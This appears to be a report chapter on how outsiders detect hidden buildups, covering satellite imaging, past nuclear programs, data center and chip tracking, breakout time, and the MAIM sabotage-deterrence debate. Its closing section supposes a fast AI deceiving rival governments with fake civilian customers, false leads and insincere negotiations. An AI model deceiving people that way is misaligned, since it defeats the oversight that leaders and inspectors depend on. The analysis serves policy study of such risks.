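Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land at least every five days, and anyone can download the pictures for free. Each pixel covers 10 meters, which is enough to show that somebody has cleared a field but not what they are building on it. The American company Planet photographs nearly all land about once a day, at 3 to 4 meters per pixel. The sharpest pictures on general sale have pixels of about 30 centimeters, so a car is roughly 15 pixels long. The satellites that take them cover much less ground, so customers usually have to request a particular place. Operators can then photograph it daily or more often if the sky is clear.

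Other sensors fill some of the gaps. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's heat images, at 3.5 meters per pixel, often show a data center starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu also promises oversight in any weather, which seems overstated because thick cloud blocks heat radiation. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but they record shapes and surfaces, not temperatures.

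More frequent pictures help only if somebody understands them. Suppose an analyst gets a clear picture of a site every five days and has a 2 percent chance of recognizing what the site is each time. Recognition would take 50 pictures on average, or about eight months. Daily pictures would cut the delay to 50 days. Raising the chance of recognition to 20 percent would cut it to 25 days, even with a picture only every five days.

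This calculation assumes that each picture gives an independent chance of detecting the buildup. But an analyst who has decided that a site is a warehouse may keep interpreting new pictures of it as a warehouse. Several of the worst intelligence failures happened in roughly this way.

### How long past programs went undiscovered

Nuclear weapons programs offer the best record of attempts to hide a large buildup, because governments have worked hard to conceal them from others who were searching hard for them. In the table, discovery means that outsiders publicly identified the site or confirmed what it was. Some governments knew earlier, and several of the starting dates are approximate.

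| Program | Work began | Discovery | Delay | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | Early 1958 | December 1960 | Almost 3 years | Reactor running around the end of 1963 |
| Magnetic uranium enrichment, Iraq | About 1982 | June 1991 | About 9 years | A little weakly enriched uranium by 1991 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years | Small tests in 2003, more enrichment from 2006 |
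| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Enrichment from December 2011 |
| Yumen missile silos, China | March 2020 | June 2021 | 15 months | Missiles in some Chinese silo fields by 2023 |
| Hami missile silos, China | March 2021 | July 2021 | Under 5 months | As above |

Iraq's program is the worst detection failure in the table. It enriched uranium with magnets, as the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had. The United States had given up this method as inefficient, and Western analysts didn't expect anyone to revive it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research center but checked only the material Iraq had declared. During the Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, without knowing what it was for. A defector described the program after the war. In June 1991,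 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of the magnets.

American spy planes photographed Israel's Dimona site in 1958, soon after work began, but the American government didn't conclude that it was a reactor until late 1960. An official review the next month found that agencies could have worked this out much earlier from information they already had. Identifying the reactor didn't establish its purpose. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s and reported no proof of weapons work, though historians generally think Israel had its first nuclear device by 1967.

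An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the Natanz plant. Outsiders found it fairly early, but they had missed most of Iran's centrifuge research over the 17 years since it began in 1985. American, British and French leaders announced the discovery of the Fordow plant a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it, but their intelligence services had already been following the site for some time. Fordow's size suggested its purpose, because it had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

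China's missile silos took outsiders the least time to find. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 of them near Yumen in images from the satellite company Planet. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami. Daily images helped, and so did experience, since the domes over the silos resembled ones that Chinese builders had already used at a training site. The American military said the public had discovered what the military had been saying all along, so it had presumably seen the silos first.

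In the cases that went badly, observers could usually see the site but did not understand what it was, as happened with Dimona, which they photographed, and Tarmiya, which they bombed. They also relied too much on what governments chose to declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how inspectors check declared material and facilities, and how later agreements, the Additional Protocols, extended these checks to certain non-nuclear sites. The IAEA pushed for those agreements largely because of Iraq.

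The true average delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because it can't include programs that nobody ever found. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president confirmed the program in 1993, although other governments had long suspected it.

Nor does anyone have a good measurement of the overall chance of detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that helps secret programs and technology that finds them. If *x* measures how far detection is ahead, the chance of finding a program is

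1 / (1 + e^(−0.4*x*))

The model gives a 50 percent chance of detection when neither side is ahead. The chance reaches 90 percent, the IAEA's approximate target for noticing significant diversions of nuclear material, when *x* is about 5.5. If countries started one secret program every five years, an average of one per decade would go undiscovered at 50 percent detection, and 0.2 per decade at 90 percent. However, the 50 percent is an assumption, and the 90 percent is the IAEA's goal rather than its success rate.

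Most of the discoveries in the table still left years of warning because the programs were slow. Fordow went unnoticed for two years, but it did not enrich any uranium for another two. Tesla's Shanghai factory and xAI's data center in Memphis each took less than two years to build, so with the same delay they would have been finished before they were noticed.

### Tracking AI data centers

Data centers are the part of an AI buildup that outsiders watch most closely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group finds them through news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media, and sometimes by searching overhead images of a county. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse, its researchers look for the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits often list the address, the owner and the number of generators.

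The researchers then estimate how much power the site can use. They count the cooling units, work out each unit's capacity from details such as the number and width of its fans, and divide the total by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. At Google's data center in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit.

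Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably uses between 71 and 140. In one case, the researchers mistook a different kind of cooler at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated the site's power use at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

As of November 6, 2026, the group estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. This coverage figure doesn't measure the chance of finding a secret site. It could understate that chance because most of the missing capacity is probably in places that nobody has hidden, since the researchers concentrate on large, mostly American sites that began operating in 2024 or later. It could also overstate the chance, because the owners of the sites in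 the database mostly weren't trying to avoid attention.

Observers have little time to spot even the largest sites, which go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Free satellite pictures can show the land being cleared, so someone watching the right place could have well over a year's notice. A company that moves into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis, skips the land clearing.

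### How small a data center can observers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how large a data center has to be for outsiders to find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. They conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use around 10 megawatts. At that size, the cooling equipment is unusual for such a small building. For comparison, xAI's 200,000-chip machine is about 20 times as large.

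The 10-megawatt figure rests on one test, in which an image classifier found every data center above that power and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that other methods may find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also says that intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and lists sales records and interviews with technicians as further sources of information. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively concealing it, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

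The same amount of power supports more computing every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' energy efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues for three years, a 10-megawatt site will be able to run the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips rather than buildings.

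Chips are easier to follow at the start, because a handful of companies make nearly all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller firms that someone could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million would remain unlinked to an owner, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

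Chip smuggling shows how well detection works when people are trying to avoid notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and news investigations gave evidence for nearly 300,000. If the middle estimate is right, a little under half of the smuggled computing power had left a public trace by the end of 2025, but this fraction is very uncertain because nobody knows the real total.

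The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power a government could divert just before an agreement to limit AI. According to a comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year ahead, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which another comment says doesn't yet account for detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

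Even a small share of the world's computing would need a lot of electricity. At the H100's efficiency, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would use about 1.5 gigawatts, and after three years of efficiency improvements they would still use more than 350 megawatts. So even if someone could have the chips without leaving unambiguous evidence of a violation, running them might still be noticed.

These estimates are much more useful for judging what observers can find than how soon they would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long detection would take, and their 10-megawatt limit applies to finished sites with the cooling already in place. The nuclear cases remain the best available guide to detection delays, which ranged from a few months to nine years.

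An international agreement could make a hidden buildup easier to detect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that if governments made a serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years, partly by installing special hardware there. That would show what declared sites are doing, but countries would still have to look for undeclared ones.

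### When the activity is visible but the purpose isn't

Nobody could miss the plants needed to make ten million humanoid robots a year, but a rival could watch every stage of construction without learning what the owner planned to use the robots for. Tesla and Chinese carmakers already build on a similar scale, and the same robots could stack shelves, assemble weapons or build more robots.

Data centers raise the same problem. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because cloud companies keep their contracts secret. An article in War on the Rocks notes that data centers and their power sources are visible, but that finding out how the computers have been used requires something like their own logs. Looking for high power demand narrows the search only a little, since American cryptocurrency miners alone run 137 known sites with a combined capacity of about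 10 gigawatts.

Buildings also don't show how capable the AI inside them is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* disputes that governments can judge a rival's progress from its chips and data centers, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would recognize a critical threshold before a rival crossed it. This seems right for software, because a better algorithm can make an AI system far more capable without changing the building, its cooling equipment or its electricity use. If the owner then needed a slow industrial buildup, outsiders would have a second chance to notice.

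Production can also be spread over many places. Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year, many of them in scattered workshops, while Russia is trying to find and bomb them. More sites give observers more chances to notice something. If observers have a 5 percent chance per year of noticing each of 50 workshops, and those chances are independent, they have a 92 percent chance of noticing at least one. But one workshop with a few machines looks like ordinary business, and finding it would reveal little about the other 49.

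Scattered workshops still depend on more concentrated suppliers. Humanoid robots need millions of precision reducers, which few factories make. Anyone who could see those factories' orders could estimate the number of robots without finding any assembly sites. This works less well against a country that makes its own reducers, or a buyer who seems to have a normal commercial reason for ordering them.

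Fast thinking should also help the people looking for a hidden buildup. A program could compare new pictures of every building site in the world with permits, shipping records and job advertisements, which no team of analysts has time to do. It would still raise false alarms. If it checked 20,000 data centers and wrongly flagged 1 percent, investigators would have to look into 200 innocent sites, perhaps to find one that mattered. They could rule out many of these from records, but they would need to get inside some of them, which takes the owner's consent or a spy.

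Some evidence distinguishes military purposes from commercial ones. Weapons need explosives, test flights and training grounds, while a company that sells robots has customers who can confirm that they received them. But this evidence may come late. Suppose a robot factory takes a year to build, sells its robots normally for two years, and then starts delivering them to an army. Its rivals have known about the factory for three years, but only the robots' destination has changed, and pictures of the building won't show that.

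## What could defenders do with the warning?

A government that notices a rival's buildup still needs time to decide what the buildup is for and to respond. Suppose the rival starts building a factory that will take nine months to finish. Defenders notice the construction in month 2, and their analysts and ministers argue until month 5, when they agree that the factory will make weapons. They then have four months left to act. The table does the same for two other projects, and all its numbers are illustrative.

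| | Nine-month factory | 24-month factory | Six-month conversion of an existing plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders notice the work | Month 2 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
| They agree on its purpose | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
| Time left to act | 4 months | 19 months | None |

Defenders notice the conversion later because it requires no land clearing, and the plant is ready by the time they agree on its purpose. A six-month response would come too late for the nine-month factory but would leave more than a year to spare in the 24-month case.

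The deadline may be later than opening day, since a new factory can take a long time to reach full output, as Willow Run did. Defenders can also overlap steps, as builders do. Suppose a six-month response consists of four months of preparation, which commits nobody to anything, and two months of action. Defenders who start preparing in month 2, while they are still arguing, can finish in month 8.

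### Nuclear breakout time

Nuclear experts have reasoned like this for decades. In a 1979 paper reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter argued that usable warning cannot start until somebody can reliably tell a military program from civilian activity. They worried that a country stockpiling plutonium for power stations could do most of the work openly and then make a bomb within days. American scientists had assembled the first test bomb in 26 hours.

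Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kilograms enriched to 90 percent. Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium the country already has, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the country's centrifuges, according to JINSA (2022), a Washington advocacy group. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that the definition excludes the time needed to design and build the bomb.

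The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. It capped Iran's stock at 202 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and let it enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

A rough calculation shows why enrichment would take about a year under those limits. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units, and starting with Iran's permitted stock would have reduced that by almost 1,000. If each centrifuge does about 0.8 units a year, 5,060 centrifuges do about 4,000 units a year, so the remaining work takes a little under a year.

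Nobody seems to have derived the one-year target from a list of what defenders would have to do. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* judged a year sufficient because the American government was comfortable with it. JINSA thought less than two months might be too short to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond effectively.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began breaking the limits a year later. These are estimates of how much warning remained:

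| When | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Just before the agreement | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the agreement | About 12 months |
| September 2020 | About 4 months |
| Early 2024 | Enough for seven bombs within a month |
| Since June 2025 | Outsiders can't check the stock |

The 2020 figure comes from JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020). Ford (2025) gives the 2024 figure, citing the Institute for Science and International Security.

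By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Enriching one bomb's worth from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 1 percent of the 4,800 units, so even the 5,060 old centrifuges could do it in about five days once technicians had rearranged them. Each bomb would use about 44 kilograms of the stock, which is consistent with the IAEA's estimate that Iran had enough for up to ten.

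Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. Until then, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. So other governments had watched the breakout time shrink for six years without agreeing on a response.

The bombing appears to have slowed Iran down. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). But outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program as a result. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile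 after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

A second war began in February 2026. That November, Iran told the IAEA that inspections couldn't resume until the American military threat was lifted, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Defenders who attack early may therefore have much less warning next time.

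### Why leaders don't act on warnings

The nine-month example allows three months for argument, which may be optimistic. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised an American government that had so many clues. The clues were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of them, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. Many other signals, which she called noise, suggested that Japan would attack Siberia or move south.

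Earlier false alarms had also lowered America's guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't win (History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*). In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. He added that people often can't rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and by then it is usually too late (SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018)).

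The political scientist Richard Betts puts more of the blame on leaders. He argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that they often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an Arab attack was likely, and none came. When the danger returned in October, he had lost so much credibility that he couldn't persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise.

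Even a good warning can look like a false alarm if the defender mobilizes and the attacker cancels as a result. Meanwhile, an official who always predicts peace can build an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British official who told worried colleagues every year from 1903 to 1950 that there would be no war, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

Betts doubts that reorganizing intelligence agencies can fix this. Assuming the worst about every ambiguous sign, for example, would catch more real threats but produce more false alarms, each of which makes the next warning easier to ignore.

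Waiting for certainty is a mistake when acting requires little sacrifice. Suppose a response would cause a loss of *c*, but would prevent a loss of *L* if the buildup is hostile. It is worth making once the chance of hostility exceeds *c*/*L*. If *L* is 20 times *c*, the chance only has to exceed 5 percent. If the response is a war that would cause half as much loss as it would prevent, leaders need to be more than 50 percent sure. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyzes a richer version of this problem, in which an analyst must choose between warning now and learning more while the situation changes. Even the simple version gives defenders a reason to start in month 2 with reversible steps that sacrifice little, and to leave the more damaging ones until they know more.

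Leaders can act quickly when the evidence is clear. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies noticed a surge in Soviet military supplies to Cuba, but their September 19 estimate missed the nuclear missiles, as its main author, Sherman Kent (1964), recalls in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. A spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14. President Kennedy saw the evidence on October 16 and announced a naval blockade six days later. The Navy already had the ships for a blockade, and the photographs settled most of the argument about the purpose of the Soviet buildup, which a picture of a robot factory would rarely do.

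### Talking, refusing to sell, building and sabotage

Negotiation is usually too slow for a four-month window. The Iran nuclear talks took 20 months to get from the interim deal of November 2013 to the final text of July 2015. But the interim deal had already lengthened the breakout time, because Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent and diluted or converted the uranium it had at that level (Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*). Defenders facing a factory could likewise ask for a pause in construction while they negotiate inspections. If the builder refuses even a pause, that is some evidence about the factory's purpose.

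Export limits work only on things that haven't arrived yet. In the earlier small-factory example, equipment delivery took 14 of the 26 months, so a supplier who canceled the order in month 5 could still have stopped the project. Once the machines are on site, a ban does little until they need spare parts. The suppliers also have to agree. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, Canada ended nearly all its nuclear cooperation with India, but the United States continued its own.

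Sanctions can also disrupt inspections. In September 2025, after an agreement in Cairo, Iran let inspectors into some undamaged facilities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the UN restored its sanctions later that month and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement.

A defender can also build its own factory. If it starts in month 5 and builds at the same speed, it finishes five months after its rival. This response doesn't have to be complete before the rival's factory opens, which makes it attractive when time is short. If industry doubles every 12 months, a five-month lead gives the rival about a third more industry than an otherwise equal defender. That may be tolerable, unless the rival's first few months of production are enough to win a war. But if both sides build in response to each other, each has more to fear from the other's factories.

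Sabotage can be the quickest response if the preparations are already in place, but getting spies or malware into a guarded site can take years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past sabotage of the nuclear programs of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. The damage has often been temporary. Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy water equipment at Vemork in February 1943, but the plant was producing again within months and the Allies had to bomb it.

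Saboteurs may also hit the wrong part of a program. JINSA estimated that an explosion at Iran's centrifuge assembly plant in July 2020 probably delayed a large expansion by at least a year. But it didn't lengthen the breakout time, because that depended on centrifuges and uranium Iran already had. Wrecking a half-built robot factory would similarly not affect the robots that existing factories had already made.

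### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If the threat of sabotage were frightening enough, nobody would have to carry it out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers are approaching this kind of deterrence with AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

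A state that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would fear for its survival, whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. It would therefore try to stop the project, first by covertly interfering with training, then by open cyberattacks and, if those failed, by physical strikes on data centers or their power supply. Since every state would expect this, none would try to race ahead.

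Deterrence by threat of sabotage needs a stage of development that outsiders can see in time and that sabotage can prevent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes that the central assumption. Software is difficult because a better algorithm may be invisible from outside, and its owner can copy the finished system to other computers before anyone strikes. A large factory is easier to see and can't be copied overnight. Deterrence might therefore work better against an industrial buildup than against the AI research that precedes it. By then, however, the leader may have a superintelligent system helping to defend its factories.

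The rival also has to believe the threat. Bombing another nuclear power's data center could start a war, so a government that is only 10 percent sure of the danger would probably hesitate, and its rival would know that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can both see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the concern that projects could become too secure for covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat and make any crisis dangerous.

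Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the parallel with nuclear deterrence. One weakness of the parallel is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state using MAIM would have to strike at something that might become dangerous later. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it makes sense to agree on measures that keep the threats from escalating.

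The prediction about motives is plausible, but Iran is a discouraging precedent for deterrence. It enriched uranium to 60 percent for four years under open threats of attack. The threats may have helped keep it from building a bomb, but it still got close, and its enemies eventually attacked.

### Deception and shared gains

The builder can use the warning period too. In four months, a mind working at 100 times human speed can do about 33 years of thinking, and it could use some of that time to confuse its opponents. It could give the factory real civilian customers, leak hints about harmless projects so that analysts raise false alarms, or open negotiations it doesn't intend to finish. Defenders with their own fast AI could check these stories against shipping records and photographs. But their leaders still have to decide at human speed, and the builder only has to keep them undecided until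 the factory opens.

A builder may not need to deceive anyone if the buildup makes its neighbors richer. If its robots halved the cost of housing in ten countries, each country would lose a great deal by joining an embargo and gain little unless most of the others joined. Some might be right to welcome the factories, since most industrial growth isn't a preparation for conquest. But they would depend more on the builder every year, which would make it harder to object later.

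The Wohlstetters and Jones saw something similar in the nuclear trade. In 1977 Britain's state nuclear company argued that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons obliged it to separate plutonium for countries without such weapons. It also had a billion-dollar contract to do this for Japan. Much of the nuclear help given to India had been small, such as shipments of heavy water and training for a few engineers. Mid-level officials could approve these requests with little thought for high policy, and when one did reach a senior official, its small size reassured them.
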